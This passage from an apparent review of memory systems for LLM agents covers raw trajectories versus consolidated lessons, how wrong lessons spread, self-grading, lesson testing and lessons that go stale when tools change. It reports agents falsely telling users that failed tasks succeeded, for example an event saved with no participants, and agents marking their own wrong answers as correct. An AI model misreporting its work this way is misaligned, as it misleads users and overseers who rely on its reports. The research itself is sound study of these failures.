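| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

Of the three systems that write combined lessons, ACE did best, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites everything, gained little or nothing. But 16 records worked at least as well as ACE's whole playbook. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 of 100 tasks with one version of ACE and at most 70 with records, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

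In these comparisons, a model had summarised each run before it was stored, so the records were not completely raw. On ALFWorld, for instance, it turned each trajectory into a description of the situation, a tidied record and some guidelines. The results therefore favour keeping one summary per run unchanged over combining many runs into lessons, but they do not show that agents should avoid summaries.

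### Letting the agent choose

On ARC-AGI Stream, the researchers also let agents manage their own memory. At each step, an agent could retain trajectories, delete them or consolidate them into lessons. They compared this with two restricted versions. One had to consolidate every time and kept no trajectories, while the other could retain or delete trajectories but could not write lessons.

Agents with a free choice quickly filled the space for trajectories and wrote few lessons. According to the abstract, they were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. Agents that could not write lessons did as well as those with a free choice, or better. The researchers then took the memories of free-choice agents at four points and hid either the trajectories or the lessons. The trajectories alone preserved nearly all of the benefit, while the lessons alone never raised accuracy above the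 no-memory baseline.

Another set of results, averaged over ten runs, shows no consistent benefit from giving agents the choice. After 400 steps, accuracy was 49.0 per cent with a free choice and 43.2 per cent with forced consolidation when puzzles came one at a time. Forced consolidation did better with batches of 8 (47.8 against 39.8 per cent) and of 32 (59.0 against 55.4 per cent). These agents may have read only their lessons, not the trajectories they had kept, which would fit the finding that the lessons contributed little.

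The puzzles also suit stored trajectories unusually well. Six rules and seven changes make only 42 combinations, so after a few hundred puzzles an agent has probably stored a program that solves a puzzle much like the next one.

### Which part of the update does the damage

A further experiment restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update when puzzles came one at a time.

| At each update, the model could | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
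|---|---|
| Read and rewrite the earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| Read the earlier lessons but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Read the earlier lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6 |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that rewriting lessons in place does the most damage of any single part. Preventing rewrites added 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation of the first score over its ten runs, while hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. An existing lesson can bias the next one even if the model leaves it unchanged. But with eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model also uses them to see where new material belongs.

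A model that could not see its earlier lessons wrote each one once, from the trajectories alone. It scored 70.0 per cent, almost the same as the 70.4 per cent for trajectories stored in plain language. Writing a lesson once therefore seems to have lost little on these puzzles, apart from the exact code. But the model could not check whether a new lesson repeated an old one. With eight puzzles per update, it wrote nearly five times as many entries as a model that could see the earlier ones, and eventually its entries no longer fitted in its input.

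### Raw records or lessons

Hu, Long and Wang found that insights carried over to a new kind of chore better than raw trajectories did. That appears to conflict with these results, but their agents never rewrote an insight, so the experiments tested abstraction without repeated consolidation. Kim and colleagues' coding insights were also written only once. This section's evidence against lessons mostly concerns lessons that a model kept revising or that combined many runs.

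The test tasks also differed. When an agent meets the same kind of task again, an old trajectory contains most of the answer, including the exact commands, so a general lesson can only lose useful detail. Those commands may be wrong for a different kind of task, and leaving them out then helps. Hu, Long and Wang's own results fit this pattern, since raw trajectories worked better for an agent that only did cleaning tasks.

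There is less evidence on lessons that are both rewritten repeatedly and used for another kind of task. The ScienceWorld sequence suggests that such lessons do harm, because the agent that consolidated all its tasks together fell far behind. But ACE and Hippocam also revise their memories continually, and both showed large gains when they carried experience from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld, though only in single runs. ACE edits separate entries and Hippocam can go back to the original messages, so neither depends on a single text that a model rewrites whole.

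Keeping every trajectory takes many tokens. On ARC-AGI Stream, 400 puzzles take up about 99,000 tokens even without their solutions, and records of long web tasks would take more. An agent could keep the trajectories in storage, wait until it has several of the same kind, and write a lesson from them instead of from an earlier lesson. LifeMem does something close to this. It distills skills from groups of similar trajectories and keeps both the skills and the trajectories.

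## How a wrong conclusion spreads and returns

A lesson can be wrong from the start or become wrong during consolidation. In either case, the error can mislead the agent in later tasks and reappear in new lessons.

### One wrong rule through the loop

The earlier rule "To put a mug away, take it straight to the cabinet" came from a task that did not ask for a clean mug. An agent that retrieves it for the task "put a clean mug in cabinet" moves a dirty mug from the countertop to the cabinet without washing it.

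In ALFWorld, the game would not signal success, and a model reading the failed run might identify that the agent never washed the mug. But suppose that a language model judges the run instead and labels it a success because the mug is in the cabinet. The software stores the trajectory with that label, and another call to the model turns it into a new lesson, "A mug from the countertop can go into the cabinet without washing". Because the new lesson comes from a task that required a clean mug, similarity search may rank it even higher than the original rule the next time such a task arrives.

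The unwashed mug is an example of error propagation, in which a stored error causes a failure in a later task. The new lesson is an example of error reproduction, because the model has drawn the same wrong conclusion again from a run that the original error influenced.

A wrong lesson can persist even when the run is labeled correctly. An agent that follows a rule to search every drawer before looking on the countertops wastes steps, but it may still finish the chore. The game then correctly marks the run as a success, and the model that writes the lesson reads a successful run that began with the drawers.

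Suppose a developer now finds the original mug rule and deletes it. The new lesson is a separate entry, so it stays in the bank, and so does the trajectory. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a lesson doesn't remove the lessons derived from it or the records of attempts that it influenced. The developer can delete the derived lessons too, but a model could still infer the rule a third time from the trajectory.

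Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities:

```
chance of storing a faulty descendant = q × α × η
```

Here q is the chance that the records used to write a new lesson include an attempt for which the agent had retrieved a faulty lesson. If they include one, α is the chance that the new lesson is faulty, and η is the chance that the software then stores that faulty lesson. If q, α and η were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, about 12 per cent of calls to write a lesson would add a faulty lesson based on such records to the bank. A developer can reduce q by withholding the affected records from the model that writes lessons, or reduce η by testing lessons before storing them. The formula does not show that faulty lessons cause more faulty lessons, because a model given the affected records may write a faulty lesson for some other reason.

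### How closely agents follow old records

Errors propagate only if the agent acts on what it retrieves. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Each agent's memory bank stores past tasks and the agent's outputs, but no separate lessons. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini for all three agents.

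Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the tasks in the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. With EHRAgent, for example, they compared questions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and code with a plagiarism detector. As the banks of records grew and the software found closer matches, the outputs also became more similar to the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they found the same pattern when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ran AgentDriver.

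These measurements do not prove that the agents copied. Two similar questions often have similar correct answers, so an agent without memory would also write similar code for them. Xiong and colleagues plotted running averages, which can rise together as the bank grows even if the underlying quantities are only loosely related on individual tasks. For AgentDriver, the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the planned path and the correct one, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

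### Storing everything or only good records

Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for adding records. One kept the starting bank fixed, and another stored every attempt. A third stored only attempts that a language model approved, although for EHRAgent this approval was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strictest rule compared each output with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the final number of records in brackets.

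| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

When EHRAgent stored everything, it succeeded on about 92 fewer of its 2,392 tasks than with a fixed bank, to which nothing was added. AgentDriver succeeded on about 161 fewer of its 2,000, and CIC-IoT Agent's results barely changed. Storing only what a model approved helped EHRAgent a lot, but AgentDriver did worse than with the fixed bank. Only checking against correct answers improved all three agents, and an agent in real use would rarely have those answers.

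The starting banks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver already contained good examples, so the fixed bank was a strong baseline. AgentDriver's fixed bank held 180 correct paths from the training data, while every path the agent added contained some error.

### The same records without the errors

Storing everything changes both the number of records and their quality. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver and replaced the output in each retrieved record with the correct path, leaving the past situations unchanged.

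From the start, the agent did better with the correct paths than with its own records, whichever rule it used for adding records. Because the retrieved situations were the same, this gap is good evidence that errors in the stored outputs caused some of the failures. The gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval. It narrowed with the strictest rule, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records.

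The widening gap is consistent with errors leading to more errors. But the error-free agent also had a growing bank of correct paths to draw on, which could have improved its results and widened the gap even if the other agent's records got no worse.

In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's starting bank and ran the first 500 test cases. Success dropped quickly even though the agent added nothing to the bank, which shows that bad records do harm through retrieval alone. Because the agent stored no new records, the test cannot show errors building up in memory.

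### Deleting records that lead to poor results

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting records, separately and together. One removes records that the software has rarely retrieved in a recent period. The other removes a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and has done badly, on average, on the tasks where it did so. In the table, "answer key" means that correct answers determined which records the software added and which it counted as leading to poor results, while "model" means a language model decided both.

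| Judge and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Answer key, rarely retrieved | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Answer key, poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Answer key, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Model, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
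| Model, poor results | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |

Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the banks by more than half and had little effect on success. With the answer key, deleting records that led to poor results improved all three agents, although every new record in those banks had passed the strictest entry test. A record can therefore be correct for its own task and still be a bad example for others. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often matched the new task well but led to outputs unlike those stored in the records, a problem they call misaligned experience replay.

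The same rule hurt performance when a language model judged the results. The score on CIC-IoT Agent fell by 7.6 percentage points, or about 91 of its 1,200 tasks. The judge could let in bad records and cause the software to delete good ones.

None of these rules traces the later records that a bad record influenced. The software can still delete those later records under the second rule, but only after each has been retrieved several times and led to poor results.

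### Keeping the trajectories and discarding the guidance

Wang and colleagues try to limit how often agents repeat past errors by not storing lessons. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps only trajectories and a log of outcomes. For each task, it either shows the agent similar trajectories or has a model turn them into fresh guidance, which it discards after the attempt. The guidance can be a set of action patterns, a broader plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system chooses the option that has worked best on similar tasks, after applying a small penalty for the extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

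Wang and colleagues compared this design with a bank of trajectories, a bank of lessons and a bank of both. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. They tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which makes nine settings, and ran each setting three times. The table shows average success rates, with ReAct as the no-memory baseline.

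| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| All nine settings | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Stored lessons were still better than no memory on average, but worse than trajectories. Adding lessons to the trajectories lowered the average from 53.5 to 49.3 per cent, mostly because of Llama-4-Scout. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the agent did better with both lessons and trajectories than with trajectories alone.

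Inherited mistakes may not explain all of Llama-4-Scout's loss. On ScienceWorld, the agent with both kinds of memory solved only 7.2 per cent of tasks and averaged 1.2 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 calls when it had only trajectories. Wang and colleagues note that such short runs are consistent with the agent stopping too early, but they did not establish why it stopped.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in what it stores, but it also writes guidance for the current task and learns which kind of guidance to use. Either of these could raise success. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of storage. It compared two versions that both wrote guidance for the current task, one that discarded it afterwards and one that kept it for later retrieval.

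| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded | Gain from discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 | 6.7 |

Storing the guidance removed the whole benefit of memory for Llama-4-Scout and part of it for Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that old guidance can harm performance on later tasks, but it does not show how. The agent may have followed guidance that was right for one task and wrong for the next, without any error reappearing in a new lesson.

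Pruning the lessons did not solve the problem in these tests. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoRefine, a system that scores lessons by how often they accompany success, and had it delete the lowest-scoring fifth of the eligible lessons every two rounds. It did better than the plain bank of lessons in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four. However, AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deletion.

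### The evidence that errors reproduce

To test whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons, Wang and colleagues traced which lessons the agent had in context when it produced each trajectory, and which later lessons came from that trajectory. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

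Reproduction would produce this association, but so could task difficulty. Suppose an agent fails more often at heating chores than at placing chores. Lessons about heating, and later lessons drawn from heating chores, would then appear mostly in failed runs, so both generations could be flagged even if all the advice were correct.

The flags are also noisy, because a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify. If the agent solved half of all tasks, it would solve one or none of any three tasks half the time, so a harmless lesson retrieved for three tasks would have an even chance of being flagged. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal effect, and they acknowledge that they had no group sizes and had not checked the totals against the original logs.

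They also tested wrong lessons directly on 30 AppWorld tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons on the same subjects, one correct and one incorrect. The agent completed 23 per cent of tasks with no lessons, 40 per cent with the correct ones and 20 per cent with the incorrect ones. The gap between the two sets is evidence that the lessons' content mattered, in contrast to the experiments in which nonsense worked about as well as ReasoningBank's lessons. But the agent completed only about one task fewer with the incorrect lessons than with none. The test also ended after one use of each set, so it did not measure whether the errors would have returned in new lessons.

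None of these experiments tested reproduction directly. A direct test would start two agents with identical banks, add a wrong rule to one bank, delete the rule after a few tasks, and count how often each agent later wrote it on its own.

### When the agent grades its own work

A wrong record lasts longer if the software has marked it as correct. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own attempts and store the grade with the record. They define the error in a grade as

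```
b = r − U
```

where r is the stored grade and U is the true result, both 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer that the agent marks as correct has b = 1.

On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The researchers' method of checking answers varied slightly between models, so the figures are not a ranking.

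If the software ranks records by grade, an inflated grade makes a wrong record more likely to be retrieved in later tasks. For example, a hypothetical bank might hold ten correct and ten wrong records, with a grade of 1 making a record seven times as likely to be retrieved as a grade of 0. With accurate grades, wrong records would make up 10 of every 80 retrievals, or 12.5 per cent. If the agent marked five of the wrong records as correct, the share would rise to 40 of every 110, or about 36 per cent.

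If the software ranks records only by similarity, their grades don't affect which ones it retrieves. But if it shows the grades to the agent, the agent has reason to treat a wrong record as a good example when it is marked correct. Asadolahi and colleagues studied this case on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing a query in SQL, a database language. For each question, the agent received four earlier attempts with their grades. It failed 32 per cent of the time when none of the four was a wrong attempt marked as correct, and 61 per cent when all four were.

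The relationship held for simple, moderate and challenging questions, so differences between those levels do not fully explain it. Differences between databases could still explain part of it. If a database has confusing column names, the agent will probably get both the earlier questions and the new one wrong, whether or not it copies anything.

### How far the errors build up

Asadolahi and colleagues turned these measurements into a model of how a bank fills with errors. Let p be the share of records marked as correct that are actually wrong, and e the agent's failure rate. With their figures, each round works like this:

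```
e       = 0.32 + 0.38 × p
next p  = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))
```

The first line raises the failure rate as the bank gets worse. The second accounts for how the agent graded its own queries. It marked 76 per cent of the wrong ones and 90 per cent of the right ones as correct. If the bank starts with no errors, p reaches 28 per cent after one round, 39 after two and 43 after three, then levels off near 45. In the actual bank, 42 per cent of the records marked as correct were wrong.

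The close match does not show that the loop made the bank worse, although Asadolahi and colleagues interpret it as evidence that errors compound. An agent without memory could produce a similar figure. On the same questions, the no-memory agent failed 47.6 per cent of the time. If it graded its queries in the same way, 43 per cent of those it marked as correct would be wrong, even with no feedback from earlier mistakes.

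### Correcting the grades

A better test is to correct the grades and see whether the agent improves. Asadolahi and colleagues' method, LUCID, looks for signs of error that software can check without having the correct answer. It flags a query that crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also flags an empty result when the question should have an answer, and a query that searches for a name missing from the question, because the agent may have copied that name from an old record. LUCID then changes the stored grade from 1 to 0 and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

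About 90 per cent of the flagged records were wrong, compared with 46 per cent of all records. LUCID missed many errors because a wrong query often runs normally and returns a plausible result. The table gives the percentage of BIRD questions answered correctly in two random task orders.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
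| Memory with grades corrected by LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

Memory with inflated grades was still slightly better than no memory, by about 25 questions, and correcting some of the grades added about 44 more. Both versions with memory used the same models, prompts and retrieval method, so this is fairly good evidence that the false grades had reduced the benefit of memory. However, it comes from one benchmark and two runs.

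Asking a stronger model to check the stored grades did little to improve them in Asadolahi and colleagues' tests on Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers. Before any correction, the grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised this to 0.32, and averaging three models' grades raised it to only 0.27. A checker that looked up evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

The models failed as checkers largely because they tended to approve the same wrong answers as Haiku. If Haiku marks a wrong answer as correct and the second model agrees, the grade stays at 1. Adding a third model that makes the same mistake doesn't help. Unlike the random label flips that ReasoningBank tolerated, shared mistakes give the agent a consistent set of bad examples.

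### Testing a lesson before storing it

Wang and colleagues had a model check each lesson before it entered the bank. On WebShop, with GPT-5.5 as the checker, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate with a bank of lessons rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when they permanently added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent, so lessons that a strong model approves can still make an agent worse.

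Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each lesson by having the agent attempt tasks with and without it. A model first states when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how software can check it. By default, the agent then attempts 8 tasks on which the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose cases where it does not apply, and 16 that the agent can already solve.

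Without the second group, the system would miss the fault in the mug rule, which appears only in tasks that ask for a clean mug. The system can then narrow the rule once, for example to tasks that do not ask for a clean, hot or cold mug, and test it again. If the narrower rule also fails, the system rejects it.

To be stored, a lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least 0.03, fail on at most 5 per cent of the second group, and lower the average score on the third by at most 0.01. If the agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, a single failure among the 16 tasks in the second group exceeds the limit, at 6.25 per cent. But one extra success in the first group, which could easily be luck, is enough to meet the 0.03 requirement.

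In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 others even though they had raised scores on similar tasks by enough to pass. With these rejected lessons, the agent failed an average of 22.8 per cent of the tasks designed to expose misuse, compared with 1.3 per cent with the stored lessons. A system that tested lessons only on similar tasks would have kept many of the rejected ones.

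Tang and colleagues removed each group of tests in turn. The table gives the results with the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Version | WebArena success (%) | AppWorld completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 39.8 | 78.8 |
| Without tasks the lesson should help with | 36.8 | 74.9 |
| Without tasks designed to expose misuse | 37.4 | 75.8 |
| Without tasks the agent could already solve | 38.2 | 76.9 |
| A language model's judgement in place of checks by software | 36.7 | 74.1 |

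Removing the tasks designed to expose misuse raised the share of stored lessons that proved harmful from 3.6 to 10.6 per cent. Success fell by less, 2.4 points on WebArena and 3.0 on AppWorld. Relying on a language model's judgement lowered success more than removing any one group of tests.

These comparisons are more informative than those with rival systems, many of which ran on older or different models. ACE did use the same model, and its better version completed 68.2 per cent of AppWorld tasks. But Tang and colleagues' system requires much more effort for each lesson. For each task, it can propose three lessons and test each on 40 other tasks, with and without the lesson, for a total of up to 240 attempts. It also needs an environment that has an automatic checker and lets the agent start again.

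Even the default of 16 tests leaves considerable doubt. A lesson that fails on 10 per cent of such tasks would pass all 16 about one time in five. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent would take about 59 tests without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove that a lesson's true failure rate will probably stay within the limit if the system uses enough fresh tests, but 16 is too few for that guarantee at 95 per cent confidence.

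The tests do not depend on where a lesson came from, so they can catch a faulty lesson derived from an older one even if nobody knows which older lesson influenced it. They also apply to memory banks that other people or programs can write to, which can receive deliberately false lessons as well as honest mistakes. But the tests cover only the situations that their tasks represent, so a lesson that passes may still need a check when the agent is about to use it.

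## Lessons that have gone out of date

A lesson can be correct when the agent writes it and pass every test before the software stores it, then become stale because the world has changed. One example is the lesson that quotes ALFWorld's old "put" command. ALFWorld signals that a command has failed, but some online services accept an outdated request without warning, so an agent can keep using a stale lesson and believe that it works.

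### A calendar that renames a field

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on services that change in this way. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each with pairs of versions that differ in one detail. Their group is separate from those behind BEAM and *Delivered, Not Used*.

In one pair, the calendar's field for participants is "attendees" in version A and "guests" in version B. An agent first schedules an event on version A, listing Frank and Paul under "attendees", and succeeds. The service then switches to version B, and the user asks for a security review with Grace and Erin. The agent's new tool definition, a machine-readable description of the command and its inputs, lists the field as "guests".

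In the published run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote "attendees" anyway. The calendar ignored the unknown field, returned the same "accepted" response it gives to a correct request, and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

Other pairs replace an end time with a duration, change the priority label "urgent" to "p0", or keep a number and change its meaning. For example, priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. Xu and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a real to-do app, Todoist, where 1 is the highest priority in some interfaces and 4 is the highest in others.

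The experiment compared three groups of agents. Those with valid experience did the earlier task on the same version used in the final task, those with outdated experience did it on the other version, and those with no experience did only the final task. An agent that failed the earlier task repeated it, up to ten times, so all the experience came from a success. Every agent could search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored.

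Xu and colleagues ran each change in both directions with six models: Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The table gives the percentage of final tasks completed.

| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88 | 100 | 42 |
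| Complete; a field or value changes, and the tool definition lists the new one | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and only the documentation lists the new one | 100 | 100 | 26 |

Incomplete documentation gives the range of a number but not its meaning, as in "priority is an integer from 1 to 4". In these tests, the earlier request told the agent what the numbers meant on the version it was using, but the final request did not. Agents without experience had to guess or experiment. They succeeded every time when January was month 1, but only 40 per cent of the time when January was month 0.

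### Why the agents did not notice

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run before changing anything, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6 per cent of runs, whether their experience was valid or outdated. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that a field was missing from the new definition but used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." This resembles experience-following, except that the action was correct when it was stored.

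The agents rarely recognised their failures. When agents with outdated experience failed, they reported success in 347 of 348 cases with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. A memory system that relied on such reports to label runs would store these failures as more good examples of the outdated call.

Agents with outdated experience usually recovered if they checked what the service had stored. When the tool definition listed the current fields or values, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then checked the result succeeded. Another 184 runs used the old form without checking, and 183 of them failed. The six models therefore had very different results. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time and completed all these tasks, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and completed 5 per cent.

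### How likely a change must be before experience stops paying

Experience raises success if the tool is unchanged and lowers it if the tool has changed, so its value depends on the chance of an unnoticed change. Xu and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point, but it follows by arithmetic from their averages. Let p be the chance that the tool has changed since the agent learned to use it. With incomplete documentation:

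```
success with experience = 100(1 − p) + 23p = 100 − 77p

100 − 77p = 63
        p = 37 / 77 = 0.48
```

Experience therefore pays only while the chance of an unnoticed change is below about 48 per cent.

The averages for incomplete documentation cover four changes of meaning. Two of these, the direction of the priority scale and the numbering of weekdays, also appear in the tests with complete documentation, which allows a matched comparison. For these two changes alone, the break-even point with incomplete documentation is about 49 per cent. With complete documentation, the same arithmetic gives:

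```
100 − 58p = 88
        p = 12 / 58 = 0.21
```

Complete documentation more than halves the break-even point because agents without experience can look up the answer. When a field or value changed and the documentation was complete, agents without experience always succeeded, so experience could not raise their success rate.

If a tool had a 5 per cent chance of such a change each month, a lesson about it would reach the 48 per cent threshold after about 13 months and the 21 per cent threshold after about five.

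The thresholds are averages over six models and do not apply to each model individually. With incomplete documentation, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 58 per cent for Muse-Glimmer-30B and zero for Qwen3.8-Flash, which completed every task without experience. The thresholds are also based only on whether the agent succeeded. Valid experience also reduced the average number of model calls per task from 5.1 to 3.1. A failure that the agent reports as a success may harm the user more than one it admits.

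### Memory files, retrieved notes and scripts

In the tests described so far, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested three kinds of memory that last beyond a session: a memory file written by the agent, the three most relevant entries retrieved from such a file, and a skill made up of a reusable script and a note. In these tests, the documentation was complete, and the final request depended on something from the earlier task, such as who belonged to "my review panel".

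| Where the experience was | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7 | 100 | 47 |
| Memory file | 7 | 99 | 72 |
| Retrieved entries | 10 | 96 | 76 |
| Skill | 3 | 91 | 61 |

Outdated experience lowered success in all four cases, but by less when the agent worked from notes than when it had the whole conversation. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24 to 34 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for agents with the whole conversation.

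In these tests, outdated experience was still far better than none, because the agents nearly always remembered the right people even when they used the wrong field. A memory system that deleted the whole note would lose the names along with the obsolete field. Storing the names and the field separately would let the system replace only what had changed.

More experience increased the harm. Success after a change fell from 46 per cent with one earlier task in the conversation to 33 per cent with three and 26 per cent with ten.

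### Warnings, documentation and checking the result

Xu and colleagues then tried to help agents that had outdated experience in their conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the average number of model calls in brackets. Agents with valid experience averaged 2.9 calls when the documentation was complete and 3.1 when it was incomplete.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
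|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (4.0) | 23 (4.8) |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50 (3.9) | not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29 (4.0) | not tested |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99 (3.7) | 25 (5.1) |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91 (6.5) | 69 (10.6) |
| Service returns what it stored after every change | 79 (4.6) | not tested |

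Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Agents followed the standing instruction in the system prompt (the text at the start of a conversation that sets general rules) in 98 per cent of the earlier tasks but only 4 per cent of the final ones. The instruction may have done harm, because agents that had read the old documentation were more likely to copy the old form exactly.

Moving the instruction into the request made every agent search, but this worked only if the documentation contained the answer. Checking the result was the only remedy that helped substantially in both settings. Tasks with this check took more than twice as many model calls as tasks with valid experience, and with incomplete documentation the agents still failed 31 per cent of the time. Checking also requires a service that can show what it has stored.

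Agents copied the habit of checking their results if it appeared in their history. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by checking the result, success after a change rose from 46 to 88 per cent. A stored lesson could include the same step, for example "create the event, then open it and confirm the participants". However, the experiment placed the example in the conversation, so it does not show whether agents would follow such a step in a retrieved lesson.

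The services were small, and each changed in only one way. A service that rejected unknown fields would turn many of these silent failures into visible errors, but Xu and colleagues did not test that. They registered most of their other tests in advance, but not the ones with incomplete documentation.

### When the agent has already seen the news

An agent may have information that makes an old stored item wrong but fail to connect the two. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users of a personal assistant. The stored items are facts about users rather than lessons, but advice based on them can go out of date in the same way.

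In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant has to infer that the cycling has stopped, because the user never says so. Chao and colleagues ask three kinds of question about each scenario, shown in the table with the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the original evaluation. A direct change concerns the same fact, such as a new home replacing an old one. An indirect change affects another fact, as the broken leg affects the commute.

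| Ability | Example | Direct change (%) | Indirect change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a fact is outdated | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92 | 69 |
| Rejecting an outdated assumption | Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance. | 30 | 14 |
| Acting on the change unprompted | Suggest a commute plan for this week. | 71 | 55 |

Stored lessons can go out of date because they contain assumptions. For example, a lesson to put participants in the "attendees" field assumes that the field still exists. A model may not reject such an assumption when it is outdated. GPT-5.4 rejected outdated assumptions only 2 per cent of the time when tested. This was also the weakest ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 55.2 per cent overall.

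Retrieving the new information was often not enough. A memory system called LightMem found it for 68 per cent of the questions that required the system to act on a change without being prompted, but answered 79 per cent of those questions wrongly. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, in which a model reviews older items whenever new information arrives and decides which to keep, replace or mark as outdated. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the average score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, though CUPMem still scored only 32 and 43 per cent when it had to act unprompted.

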